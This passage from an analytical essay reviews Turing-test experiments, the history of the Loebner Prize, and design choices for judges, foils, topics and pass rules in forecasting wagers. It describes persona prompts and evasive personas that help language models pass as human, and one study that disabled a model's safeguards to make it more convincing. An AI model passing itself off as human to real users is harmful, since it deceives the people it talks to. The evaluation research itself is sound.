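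When the judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typing error or a turn of phrase (27% of cases), followed by the way the conversation flowed (23%). Some said only that they could tell. The more accurate verdicts tended to rest on how directly a partner handled questions, or on a partner not knowing something any AI should know.

The students were better judges than the Prolific participants, though they still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student as the human most of the time. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, but that doesn't account for the whole difference, because they did better with nearly every kind of question. They could also ask about campus life and current slang, which let fellow students show they belonged there.

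In these games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted participants' accuracy. But participants rated their own knowledge, and the researchers did not recruit specialists, so forecasters can infer little from this result about Barnett's judges, who must understand how current systems fail.

### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen then repeated the Prolific experiment with a limit of 15 minutes. After exclusions, they had 396 games from 205 participants. Judges could no longer stop early, so every game ran for the full time. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

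GPT-5 had a win rate of 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again by the same rule, and Jones and Bergen conclude that their earlier result was not an effect of time pressure. Their data support this for conversations of up to 15 minutes. Both the model and the conversation length changed between GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific and GPT-5's 59%, so the drop can't be attributed to time.

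LLaMa and ELIZA give a fairer comparison, since both played at both lengths on the same platform. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either fall alone could easily be chance. Taken together, the two show a drop of about ten percentage points, which is harder to dismiss. If every game were independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. The table shows 56% for LLaMa in both of its last two columns, but this is a coincidence, because the five-minute figure there includes the students.

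The extra ten minutes probably helped the judges a little, but several other things changed too. The participants were different people, they couldn't stop early, and each judged two games instead of four. The number of games may matter, because in the first Prolific study accuracy was related to how many games a judge had already completed. Rahimov and colleagues read the data as showing that judges got worse with repetition, which would have given judges in the longer games an advantage unrelated to game length.

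Comparisons within each experiment don't show whether longer conversations make judges more accurate either. In the five-minute games, accuracy rose slightly with conversation length overall, but not significantly. It rose with length for LLaMa and fell for ELIZA. Judges chose when to stop, so some games may have run longer only because the judge was unsure. In the 15-minute games, where everyone had the same time, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

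*AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's own account of the work, describes both lengths as extended conversations, but they are short by the wager's standard. A judge who divides 15 minutes equally between two chat windows gives each partner seven and a half minutes of attention, a sixteenth of what the wager requires.

### No time limit

The untimed test by Temtsin and colleagues produced 37 usable games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 of the man-and-woman game. GPT-4-Turbo won only 3% of its games, as 36 of the 37 judges identified it as the machine. The researchers did not allow experts to judge, so laypeople were enough to defeat it.

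A language model's success depends on more than a time limit. The games with GPT-4-Turbo lasted about 14 minutes on average, slightly less than the 15 minutes in which GPT-5 and LLaMa beat their human competitors more often than not, so the difference between 3% and 59% must have some other cause.

Temtsin and colleagues also checked whether the duration of a game predicted the accuracy of the verdict, and found no significant effect. Only one verdict was wrong in the games with the computer, so duration could hardly have predicted accuracy there. They advise planning about 44 minutes per game, three times the average they observed, presumably because a schedule has to leave room for slow judges. Booking 15-minute slots would in effect impose a time limit on a test meant to be untimed.

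A Finnish experiment from May 2026 had no time limit either, and the machine did much better. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected it to fail because the training data contains less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct and 16 were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges had reported the lowest level of confidence. The model passed under the researchers' preregistered rule.

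These games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, the longest live tests of a recent language model so far, but the judges asked only about five questions each. Each participant judged one game while answering questions in another, switching between the two on the same screen, and a judge saw both answers to a question at the same time. Much of the time presumably went on writing and waiting. A judge in one of the 15-minute games sent about 11 messages to each partner, and so questioned the machine more than a judge in these longer games did.

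The judges gave a provisional verdict after each question, so the experiment also gives some idea of the effect of asking more questions. Of all 178 provisional verdicts, 37% were correct, 39% wrong and 24% undecided. Only 8% of the final verdicts were undecided, but correct and wrong verdicts were still almost equal in number, so the judges had become surer without becoming noticeably more accurate.

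This is partly because many judges wrongly took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author. They gave this reason for 23 of their provisional verdicts, of which two were correct and 15 wrong, because the model wrote the colloquial answer more often than the person did. A judge with a mistaken belief like this can keep collecting evidence for the wrong answer until the game ends.

Two features of the experiment may have helped the model. First, the researchers told it to write answers about as long as the human's, which removed a potentially strong clue. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), an experiment with timed group chats, people wrote 5.3 words per message on average, and the AI systems wrote more than three times as many. Second, the Finnish sample was small, so its results are compatible with judges who guess but also with judges who are right about two times in three.

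### Why the results conflict

Two older experiments bear on the same dispute. In "Human or Not?", players chatted for two minutes with no second partner for comparison, and those who faced a machine recognised it about six times in ten. For *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025), Restrepo Echavarría held ten sessions of about seven minutes over WhatsApp, and the judges identified the machine in nine. Ten sessions are too few for a precise estimate, and neither experiment used a current model.

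The table lists the three-party tests of language models. Where researchers compared several kinds of prompt, it covers only the tests with persona prompts. The row for Rahimov and colleagues covers the longer of the two versions of their test.

| Experiment | Machine | Time per game | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | About 7 minutes | 10 | 10% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit; average about 14 minutes | 37 | 3% |
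| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 5 minutes | 31 | 29% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | Up to 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B | Up to 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes | 36 | 44%, with 8% undecided |

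The win rates don't fall as the games get longer. Newer and larger models do better than older and smaller ones at every length, and the longest games ended close to an even split. This doesn't show that length is unimportant, because no two rows from different research groups differ only in length.

Instructions make a large difference. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18, with everything else the same. Segersven and Henttonen let ChatGPT write its own role description so that their skill at writing prompts would not decide the outcome. It described a Finn between 18 and 35 who hesitates, forgets details and sometimes avoids the question. Each group tested a model together with particular instructions, and different ones might have changed the result.

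The choice of judges can matter as much as ten extra minutes of conversation, or more. With the same machines, instructions and time limit, win rates were 6 to 21 points higher among Prolific participants than among students. On Prolific, win rates in fifteen-minute conversations were lower than in five-minute ones, by 9 points for LLaMa and 11 for ELIZA.

The number of partners also changes the task. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier two-party test in which judges took GPT-4o, with a persona, for a human 77% of the time. In their three-party games, GPT-4o without a persona had a win rate of 21%. Because both the format and the prompt differed, this comparison can't separate their effects.

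Rahimov and colleagues tried to measure the effect of a better test by running one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, through two versions of the Turing test. In the simple version, a person chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. The longer version lasted five minutes and had two partners, one of them human. It also used a short quiz to filter out inattentive participants and paid both the judge and the human foil a bonus if the judge chose correctly. With a persona prompt, judges' accuracy rose from 44% in the simple version to 71% in the longer one. Without the prompt, it rose from 68% to 93%.

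The authors see this as evidence that a longer, more rigorous test makes the machine easier to identify. The design can't show that the extra three minutes made the difference, since the human competitor, the quiz and the bonus were added at the same time. The two accuracies also measure different things. In the simple version, the single partner was always an AI, so a judge who answered "AI" without reading a word would have scored 100%. With two partners, a judge who chose without reading would have scored about 50%.

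The comparison is more useful for showing that minutes are a poor measure of the amount of questioning. The judges in the longer version exchanged 14 messages per conversation, while Jones and Bergen's exchanged eight under the same five-minute limit. The five questions in the long Finnish games are further evidence of this. *X-TURING* (2024), a proposal for testing machines in long dialogues, adds that people read, think and type at different speeds, so a limit in minutes puts slower participants at a disadvantage.

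*Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that reply in speech and found that the length of a dialogue alone had no significant influence on the machine's success. The systems did badly at any length. In English, judges took the most successful one for a human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers. A prediction that allows any medium, as Barnett's does, may therefore be much harder for a machine to fulfil than text tests suggest.

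### The tests nobody has published

As of October 2026, no published Turing test appears to have given expert judges two hours with a modern language model. Jones and Bergen mention tests of an hour or more, and judges who are experts in AI or psychology, only as ideas for future work. Forecasts for Barnett's question and the wager are therefore extrapolations from tests in which laypeople chatted continuously for up to 15 minutes or asked a handful of questions over a longer period.

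No live text test of a model released in 2026 seems to exist either. The newest model in any of these experiments is ChatGPT 5.2, and OpenAI has since released more capable ones. The others, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, have also been superseded. Even *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which appeared in October, uses GPT-4 and GPT-5, and its judges assessed written answers rather than holding a conversation. GPT-4-Turbo's failure is therefore poor evidence that today's systems would fail. The passes of later models are better evidence that today's systems would pass a short test, but a newer model is not necessarily a better imitator, since GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA.

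Long tests are rare mainly because people have to sit through them. *X-TURING* proposes avoiding this by generating most of the conversation. A language model receives the past dialogue of a real person, a program continues it for a number of turns, and a human joins only for the last part. This takes so little of people's time that it can be repeated often, and it can show whether a model still sounds like the same person late in a conversation. But the judge can't have used the earlier questions to set a trap, because the judge didn't choose them. Setting such traps is one of the main reasons to want a long conversation.

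A direct experiment would randomly assign judges to games of 15 minutes, one hour or two hours, with the same models, instructions, foils and payment. If that is too expensive, organisers could hold only two-hour games and ask the judges to record a private verdict every 15 minutes. These verdicts would show when accuracy stops improving, if it improves at all. A judge who has written down an early guess may defend it, so some judges should give only a final verdict for comparison.

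"A two-hour test" can mean that the judge spends two hours with each partner or divides two hours between them. In a three-party test with 40 games, the first takes 160 hours of judging and the second 80. The specification should therefore state the time for each partner. It should also set a minimum number of questions, because the published experiments differ so much in pace. At the rate of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a judge would ask each partner nearly 90 questions in two hours. A minimum of 60 would leave room for slow typists and long answers, and it would rule out tests in which the judge asks five questions and spends the rest of the time waiting.

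## What may be asked, who asks it, and who plays the human

A judge who has to ask each partner at least 60 questions could ask all 60 about baseball. Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest that began in 1991, and set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. But in the early contests, each judge's terminal had a fixed subject, and the judge had to keep to it.

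Discover magazine (1992) explained that no program of the time could handle a free-ranging conversation. The prize committee designed its test around what the programs could do, as did the organisers of the later five-minute tests.

### How a set subject protects a program

If a Turing test is limited to one subject, a program needs replies only to the questions people usually ask about that subject, and its programmer can write most of those replies in advance. Judges also can't ask about anything else without breaking the rules.

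The computer scientist Stuart Shieber was a referee at the first contest, which he describes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges from the general public talked to six programs and two people, for about seven minutes each. The programmers had chosen subjects such as Burgundy wines, dry martinis and second-grade school. Each judge ranked the eight partners from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average, both people ranked above every program, but the judges put a program on the human side of the line in eight of 60 cases.

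Five of those eight mistakes involved the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, whose subject was "whimsical conversation". The program picked up keywords and repeated the judge's sentences with the pronouns swapped. When a judge mentioned the unpleasant weather and asked for a joke, it replied with an old line about the weather and asked why the judge needed to say he or she was ready for fun. Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a way of talking, not a subject. It also meant that judges could not count nonsense against the program.

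The rules also forbade "trickery or guile". After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish and waiting for the program to repeat it, then asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both. A specification that allows any subject should therefore also allow any manner of questioning, including nonsense, repetition and attempts to override the machine's instructions.

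Shieber calls Weintraub's trick "PARRY's finesse". PARRY was a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that posed as a paranoid patient, so its evasions and sudden changes of subject looked like symptoms. Another entrant in 1991 played a seven-year-old, and Eugene Goostman used a similar trick by posing as a Ukrainian teenager. Letting judges ask about any subject doesn't defeat this trick, because such a character has an excuse for knowing nothing about most subjects.

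The restrictions continued in 1992. Education Week's *Ed-Tech Policy* (1993) lists abortion, custom cars, cooking, martial arts and pets among that year's subjects, and reports that referees walked around the room monitoring the discussions. Several judges again mistook a program for a person.

According to *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996), the programs did considerably worse after the organisers lifted the restrictions in 1995. Thomas Whalen's program, which had won in 1994 with a set subject, now played a cleaner who read no books or newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner was eager to discuss the trouble with his boss, and the program did well when the judge asked about it but badly on most other topics. PC Therapist won again, although when a judge asked it who Muddy Waters was, it replied that people who drink only water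 and walk everywhere live longer than they want to. It could still win because the contest gave a prize to the best entry every year, regardless of quality.

This before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of removing the limits on topics, because the judges also changed. In 1995 the judges all worked in the computer industry, most as journalists, and they knew how to expose such programs.

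Shieber thought the contest premature. He compares it with the Kremer Prize, set up in 1959 for human-powered flight around a half-mile figure-eight course and won in 1977. In his view, such a prize succeeds only if its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current technology. The full Turing test was far out of reach in 1991, and the restricted one had no clear purpose. A dated prediction also needs a clear purpose, but its task needn't be just beyond current technology. The forecaster only needs a task that will count as human-level whenever someone achieves it.

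### Experience that no book contains

When every subject is open, a judge can ask about things the machine has never done. Mitch Kapor based his side of the wager on this. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he accepts that a machine might get a perfect score on a college-entrance exam or win a quiz show, because these depend on storing and recalling facts. But Kapor argues that people's memory and identity grow out of their bodies, senses and feelings. Most of what people know about such experience is tacit, meaning they have never put it into words and perhaps couldn't. Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading scanned books, but a machine won't acquire knowledge that isn't in the books, and a smart judge can expose the gap by asking about what is most human.

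In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil agrees that most experience is not book learning, but says machines will also have bodies, real or virtual, and will learn by dealing with people and observing huge amounts of human interaction online. He concedes that a machine has to invent a past, and that even people find an invented history harder to defend than a real one. A machine would therefore have to surpass human intelligence to pass as human, and he bets that one will.

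Neither account has closely matched events so far. Language models learned mainly from text, as Kapor expected, but Jones and Bergen's judges found questions about human experiences among the least useful, at least in five-minute conversations.

The Finnish experiment of May 2026, in which the final verdicts split almost evenly, allows a more detailed check because Segersven and Henttonen sorted the judges' 178 provisional verdicts by the kind of evidence each judge had relied on. The score in the table is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all verdicts of that kind. A score of 1 means every verdict was correct, and 0 means equal numbers were correct and wrong.

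| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language: slang, grammar, typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| A personal self: memories, tastes, feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| A body in a physical place | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Kapor's argument concerns the rows on the personal self and the body. Signs of a self helped the judges a little, and signs of a body didn't help. But fourteen verdicts is a small sample, and the two researchers at first disagreed about how to classify 69 of the 178.

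Segersven and Henttonen also cite a result that favours Kapor. In a 2025 Turing test among rock climbers, a language model knew the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who had never climbed would probably have missed this. Unrestricted questions can test lived experience only if the judge shares it, so the rule on subjects is of little use without a rule on judges.

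### Questions people answer without thinking

The cognitive scientist Robert French described a more systematic way to reach such experience in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He called his questions "subcognitive" because the answers depend on associations that people have absorbed without noticing. In one example, the judge asks how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a new breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. The word is invented, so the answer can't be looked up, yet most people will agree that it is a bad name. Few of them could explain why it sounds heavy and unappetising.

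The judge prepares by asking ordinary people many such questions and recording their answers. In the test, the judge asks both partners the same questions and looks for the one whose ratings fit the survey. French believed that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could match the survey ratings. He concluded that the test detects specifically human intelligence and would fail a machine that was intelligent in some other way. Shieber summarises the argument as showing that the test is too difficult to be interesting.

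French wrote before machines learned from billions of sentences by people who share these associations. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues' *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) covers 72,191 short tests, with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. One of its tasks, word association, comes close to French's idea. People and five AI models each answered a cue word with one other word, and judges then said whether an answer came from a person or a machine. They recognised 58% of the human answers and 47% of the machine answers, which is little better than guessing.

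A simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled examples, did far better on the same answers. The models' associations therefore differed from people's in some regular way that individual judges could not see. French's judge, who arrives with survey results, is more like the classifier. The models, which included GPT-3 and Word2Vec, were old, so a committee should try subcognitive questions on current systems before using them. It should also let judges ask 20 or 30 of them, since a single foil can easily have an unusual opinion of one cereal name.

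### Getting judges to use their freedom

Judges who are allowed to ask anything may still ask a narrow range of questions. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges made small talk five times as often as they tested knowledge or reasoning. The Finnish judges could also ask whatever they liked, and on average they relied on fewer than three of the five kinds of evidence in the table.

The choice of subject can affect the result even when judges only read a conversation that others held. Zhang and colleagues averaged the share of humans and the share of machines that judges identified correctly. The average was 60% for conversations about technology and 53% for conversations about music, where 50% would mean that judges couldn't tell humans from machines. If most judges tend to talk about music, the machine has an advantage.

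One remedy is to require judges to cover a range of subjects. *Human or Machine?* fixed ten subjects for its speech experiment, from daily life to financial matters, and had speakers begin with the same sentence to every system. This made the systems comparable, but if developers know the list, the test resembles the early Loebner contests. It would be better to write a long list of subjects, keep it sealed until the developer has handed over the system, and then draw from it at random. A judge with 60 questions might have to ask 24 of them on six drawn subjects, with an opening question and three follow-ups on each, and choose the other 36 freely.

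Follow-up questions matter because a machine can prepare for set questions far more easily than for a judge who reacts to its answers. The Loebner organisers chose the 2018 finalists with 20 fixed questions and no follow-ups. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* said in 2023 that a suitably adapted GPT-4 would probably be indistinguishable from a person on these questions, but considered the finals still beyond any system.

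Drawn subjects can also force a judge who has just found a weakness to leave it and ask about something else, such as gardening. The rules should let judges take the drawn subjects in any order and return to earlier ones, so that the requirement only uses up some of their questions.

Developers train commercial chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and often to admit that they are AI, so some questions can reveal the machine, a problem that neither Turing nor Loebner had to consider. Zhang and colleagues ran a live three-party test in which the judges chose the topics, and every judge identified GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly. The researchers suggest that refusals were one reason, since a chatbot may answer a question about politics or killing by apologising and saying that it is an AI program. They repeated the test with LLaMA-3-70B after disabling its safeguards, and the 28 judges made some mistakes.

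Organisers could ban unsafe questions, but this would restrict the subjects again. They could also ask the developer for a version without safeguards, which a company may reasonably refuse to supply for a public event. It would be enough to remove the system's habit of admitting that it is an AI and let it refuse dangerous requests, such as explaining how to poison someone, as a person would.

### Laypeople or experts

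For his jury of 1952, Turing wanted people who were not experts on machines, whereas Barnett's question requires AI experts.

Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* gives a likely reason for his choice. He observed that whether people regard something as intelligent depends partly on their own training and state of mind. One person may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out the rules of its behaviour, does not. An expert who recognised how a machine produced its answers might therefore vote "machine" however good the answers were.

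Barnett's requirement suits a different purpose, because he offered his test as a definition of AGI. A machine as capable as a person should have no weakness that a prepared opponent can find in two hours, and a layperson who doesn't know where to look could miss a large one. Expert judges are therefore the better choice for a prediction of human-level AI, but Turing's concern is still partly valid. An expert may recognise a machine by a habit unrelated to its abilities, such as overusing a word or writing in a certain rhythm.

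An "expert" judge may be someone who knows how AI systems fail, has mastered a profession, or is good at questioning people. A good specification makes clear which kind of expertise is required.

Knowing how AI systems fail seems to help judges, though less than one might expect. In *Human or Machine?*, listeners who called themselves most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tests to 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. In the Finnish table, judges who relied on the known limits of language models had the highest score, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who said they knew about language models.

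Familiarity with AI was mostly self-reported in these studies. Barnett wants expert judges mainly because they can use what they know to ask better questions, but the listeners and the 33 experts judged finished material, so they couldn't do this.

The Finnish results show what happens to judges without this knowledge. In earlier imitation games, in which people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, language was the most reliable clue because outsiders got the local idiom wrong. Judges reasonably relied on language with ChatGPT too, but it misled them more than any other clue. In one example, the judge asked what advice each partner would give their 10-year-old self. One partner recommended starting to exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge thought the other was more likely to be human, because that partner left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form,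 even though the advice was vaguer.

Knowledge of this kind goes out of date. Someone who learned to spot the chatbots of 2023 may look for mistakes that newer systems no longer make. A prediction for 2030 should therefore require judges to have practised recently with systems of the same generation as the candidate. Practice alone may not help much, though. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, and found only a slight improvement that could have been due to chance.

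In 2003, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate professional experts, proposed a Turing test for mastery of a profession. The judge, a leading scientist, engineer or doctor, questions a machine and another leading member of the same field. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations, as one would with a colleague, and then says which one is human.

Having a leading expert question the machine in their own field removes small talk and tests professional competence directly, which is what many people mean by human-level AI. The first Loebner contests also restricted the subject, but a programmer could prepare for seven minutes on dry martinis more easily than for an astrophysicist who can keep asking why until the prepared answers run out. Still, a pass would show competence only in the fields the organisers chose, so this test would have to supplement an unrestricted conversation,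 not replace it.

Professional knowledge can also make a judge too forgiving. When Colby tested PARRY, he gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with the program and with real paranoid patients, and they did no better than chance at telling the two apart. They knew that such patients often fail to respond to what people say. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum mocked the result by proposing a typewriter with no computer as a model of a patient who never answers.

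Trial lawyers, investigative journalists and clinical interviewers might make better judges, because they know how to return to an earlier answer without warning and how to spot when somebody has avoided a question. No published experiment seems to have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that questioning matters. People who only read finished conversations recognised the machine's side 47% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was better than most other models at passing as human in that part of the study. In the live test, judges who questioned GPT-3.5 and a person side by side identified the machine every time.

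Questioning doesn't explain all of this contrast. The live judges could also compare two partners, and the machine's answers differed from the human's in length and timing despite the researchers' efforts to match them. But the contrast is far larger than any difference between experts and laypeople in these studies.

Few people have all three skills, so a panel could combine them. AI experts could, for instance, write a guide to the failures of current systems, which professional interviewers would study before doing the questioning. This would also be cheaper than paying AI experts for days of interviews. Barnett's wording would exclude this arrangement unless the interviewers became experts themselves, even though it may be just as rigorous.

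### Programs as judges

Human judges are expensive, get tired and are often wrong, so organisers may want to let software decide. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programs can judge, using 557 games from Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiment. Each program had to read the two conversations from a game and choose the one with the human partner.

The human judges had been right in 54.6% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right in 89.4% when it saw only the partners' messages. Among language models, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. Several older or smaller models were right less than half the time.

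Persona prompts made the machine harder to identify for the best language models as well as for people. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.8% without a persona prompt to 59.0% with one, GPT-5.5's from 93.4% to 57.6%, and the human judges' from 68.5% to 39.9%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same because it relies on how predictable the wording is, not on who the speaker claims to be. But it recognised ELIZA in only 59% of games, while both language models recognised it every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general.

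These figures may overstate the programs' skill as judges, since the best language-model judges came out after the models they judged and may have been trained on their output. Zhang and colleagues also gave most of their AI judges an advantage by training them on labelled examples, while the human judges had no training. These classifiers did slightly worse than people on conversations by a model missing from their training data, though the classifiers saw only single sentences. In *Human or Machine?*, nine ready-made AI models were unreliable judges of speech. A prediction for 2030 concerns systems that don't exist yet, and trained detectors are least dependable on such systems.

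Another reason not to use a detector, even one that works, is that it may identify a machine from tiny regularities in its word choice even when the machine answers every question as well as a person would. The test would then measure whether the machine's writing is statistically similar to a person's, which few people mean by human-level AI. It would also be much harder to pass than Turing's test, and a sceptic could turn an expected pass into a failure just by using a detector.

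Kurzweil's rules for the wager require three human judges and bar people with computer-enhanced intelligence, so they probably exclude AI detectors. A new specification should explicitly bar judges from using software during the interviews or before the verdict. Organisers can run a detector afterwards and publish its result separately, and can use language models beforehand to reject weak candidates with little effort.

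### The human foil

In a three-party test, the foil's knowledge, effort and background can change the result as much as the machine's abilities do.

Cynthia Clay, one of the two human foils at the first Loebner contest, talked about Shakespeare, and three of the ten judges took her for a machine. At least one of them thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare. The other foil, Lisette Gozo, discussed women's clothing and won the award for the most human participant. Both took the task seriously, so the difference came from their topics and what the judges expected of a person. An expert foil who can recall a wide range of facts also risks being taken for a machine today, since many people associate such knowledge with chatbots.

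Strangers often fail to recognise people as human when those people haven't been asked to prove it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, readers of conversations between two people labelled the speakers as human only 64% of the time. In *Human or Machine?*, Chinese-speaking listeners mistook recorded human speakers for machines 30% of the time. A foil who just answers the questions politely may therefore seem no more human than a good language model.

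A lazy foil helps the machine, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the machine gives itself away in 20% of games. An energetic foil says something unmistakably human in 60% of games and a lazy one in 10%, and the judge guesses when they notice neither sign. The machine then wins 16% of games against the energetic foil and 36% against the lazy one. With a pass mark of 30%, it passes only against the lazy foil.

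The foil's behavior matters less when the machine is weak. In the live test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Zhang and colleagues asked some foils to imitate a machine, and the judges still identified everyone correctly because people couldn't reproduce the way the program wrote. With a better machine, a foil who imitates a machine for fun could determine the result. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reports that two minutes of questioning in "Human or Not?" was typically enough to tell people from programs, except when a person was deliberately posing as a program.

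Human foils, unlike the machine, are more likely to get lazy as a test gets longer. In the wager, each foil talks to three judges for two hours apiece, or six hours per trial. That becomes 18 hours if the same foils serve in all three trials of a session. A flat fee gives the foil no reason to keep trying, so organisers should pay a bonus for every judge who recognises the foil as human, as Rahimov and colleagues did in their five-minute games. Organisers also need to supervise the foils, because a bored one could now let a chatbot write the answers.

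A shared background gives the judge and the foil an advantage over the machine. Jones and Bergen's students could ask each other about campus life, and the rock climbers could ask about fear. This advantage is fair if the machine could in principle have learned the same things, but not if it comes from something private, such as a memory of last year's conference dinner or a code word agreed on beforehand, because no machine, however capable, could match that.

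Under Barnett's question, judges might recognise the human foils, because many AI experts know one another or have read one another's work. His wording has no rule like the wager's, which bars judges from knowing the foils personally or by reputation, although the Metaculus administrators could treat a prearranged signal as cheating. A specification that asks for expert foils should add the wager's rule. If the field is too small to find strangers, the organisers can recruit judges and foils from different countries.

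The choice of foils can also rule out PARRY's finesse. If the organisers recruit foils from a known group, such as university-educated working adults who are native speakers of the test language, and tell the judges so, the machine has to pose as a member of that group. A machine posing as a confused child or an evasive patient would stand out at once. Eugene Goostman's teenage persona would not have helped it against judges who knew that every human partner was an adult native speaker.

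Organisers could go further and screen the foils. Each prospective foil might play several short games against an old chatbot, and those who lose more than once would not take part. This removes people who can't or won't show that they are human, but it also raises the standard. If half of them fail, the machine has to match the half who are more recognisably human, which is more than "human level" usually means. Organisers who screen should set the rule before any foil competes against the machine being tested, reject only the clearly inattentive, and publish how many people they turned away.

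## How many trials, and what counts as a pass

The organisers need a pass rule that sets how many verdicts to collect and what share of them the machine must win. With only a few verdicts, luck could let a weak machine pass or make a strong one fail.

### What the wager leaves open

In the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, the computer has to fool at least two of the three judges in a trial. Let p be the chance that each judge takes the computer for a human, and assume for now that the judges' verdicts are independent.

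The computer can fool exactly two judges in three ways, because any one of the three judges can be the one who isn't fooled. Each way has probability p²(1 − p). The chance of fooling all three is p³, so the chance of fooling at least two is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. If p is 30%, the computer fools exactly two judges 18.9% of the time and all three 2.7% of the time, so it passes 21.6% of trials.

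A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many of them the computer has to pass. The table shows how much the required number of passes matters.

| Chance of fooling one judge | Passes one trial | Passes at least one of three | Passes at least two of three | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 52% | 12% | 1% |
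| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 99% | 88% | 48% |

A computer that fools 30% of judges wins a session of three trials about half the time if it has to pass only one, and about once in a hundred if it has to pass all three. With $20,000 at stake, the expected payout differs by about $10,000 between these two readings. If there are also two early sessions, the computer gets nine trials and has an 89% chance of passing at least one.

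The table covers only the judges' labels. Kurzweil's rules also include a ranking test, which lowers the computer's chances. Suppose each judge ranks the computer last 70% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to give it any of the other three places. Suppose also that each judge ranks the foils at random and labels only the last-placed candidate a machine. The computer then passes both tests in 12.4% of trials, compared with 21.6% for the labels alone. Its chance of winning the session is 33% if it needs one pass, 4% if it needs two and 0.2% if it needs three.

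The ranking test also makes the strictest reading, which requires passing all three trials, unfair to Kurzweil. If the computer is indistinguishable from the foils, every order is equally likely, and it passes the ranking test 56% of the time. It would pass all three trials only 18% of the time, so Kapor would usually win even if the imitation were perfect. Requiring two passes out of three is the most sensible of the three readings, because a perfect imitation then wins 59% of sessions and the weak computer only 4%. A perfect imitation still loses two sessions in five because nine verdicts are too few to identify it reliably.

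Long interviews partly make up for the small number of judges. If two hours of questioning reduce a computer's chance of fooling each judge from 30% to 10%, its chance of passing a trial on the judges' labels falls from 21.6% to 2.8%. The longer interviews help only if the extra time exposes weak machines.

### How many judges

Barnett's Metaculus question requires the AI to fool at least half of the judges, but it doesn't set the number of judges. A judge counts as fooled if they rate the AI above a fifth of the foils. An AI with a 30% chance of fooling each judge passes 21.6% of the time with three judges and 4.8% of the time with 20. More judges also help a stronger AI, since one with a 60% chance of fooling each judge passes 65% of the time with three judges and 87% with 20.

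On a small panel with an even number of judges, the AI can also pass on a tied vote, since it needs to fool only half of them. At p = 30%, its chance of passing rises to 35% with four judges and to 51% with two. A specification can avoid such cases by requiring at least 20 judges and a majority of their votes.

### Why "not significantly below 50%" is a weak standard

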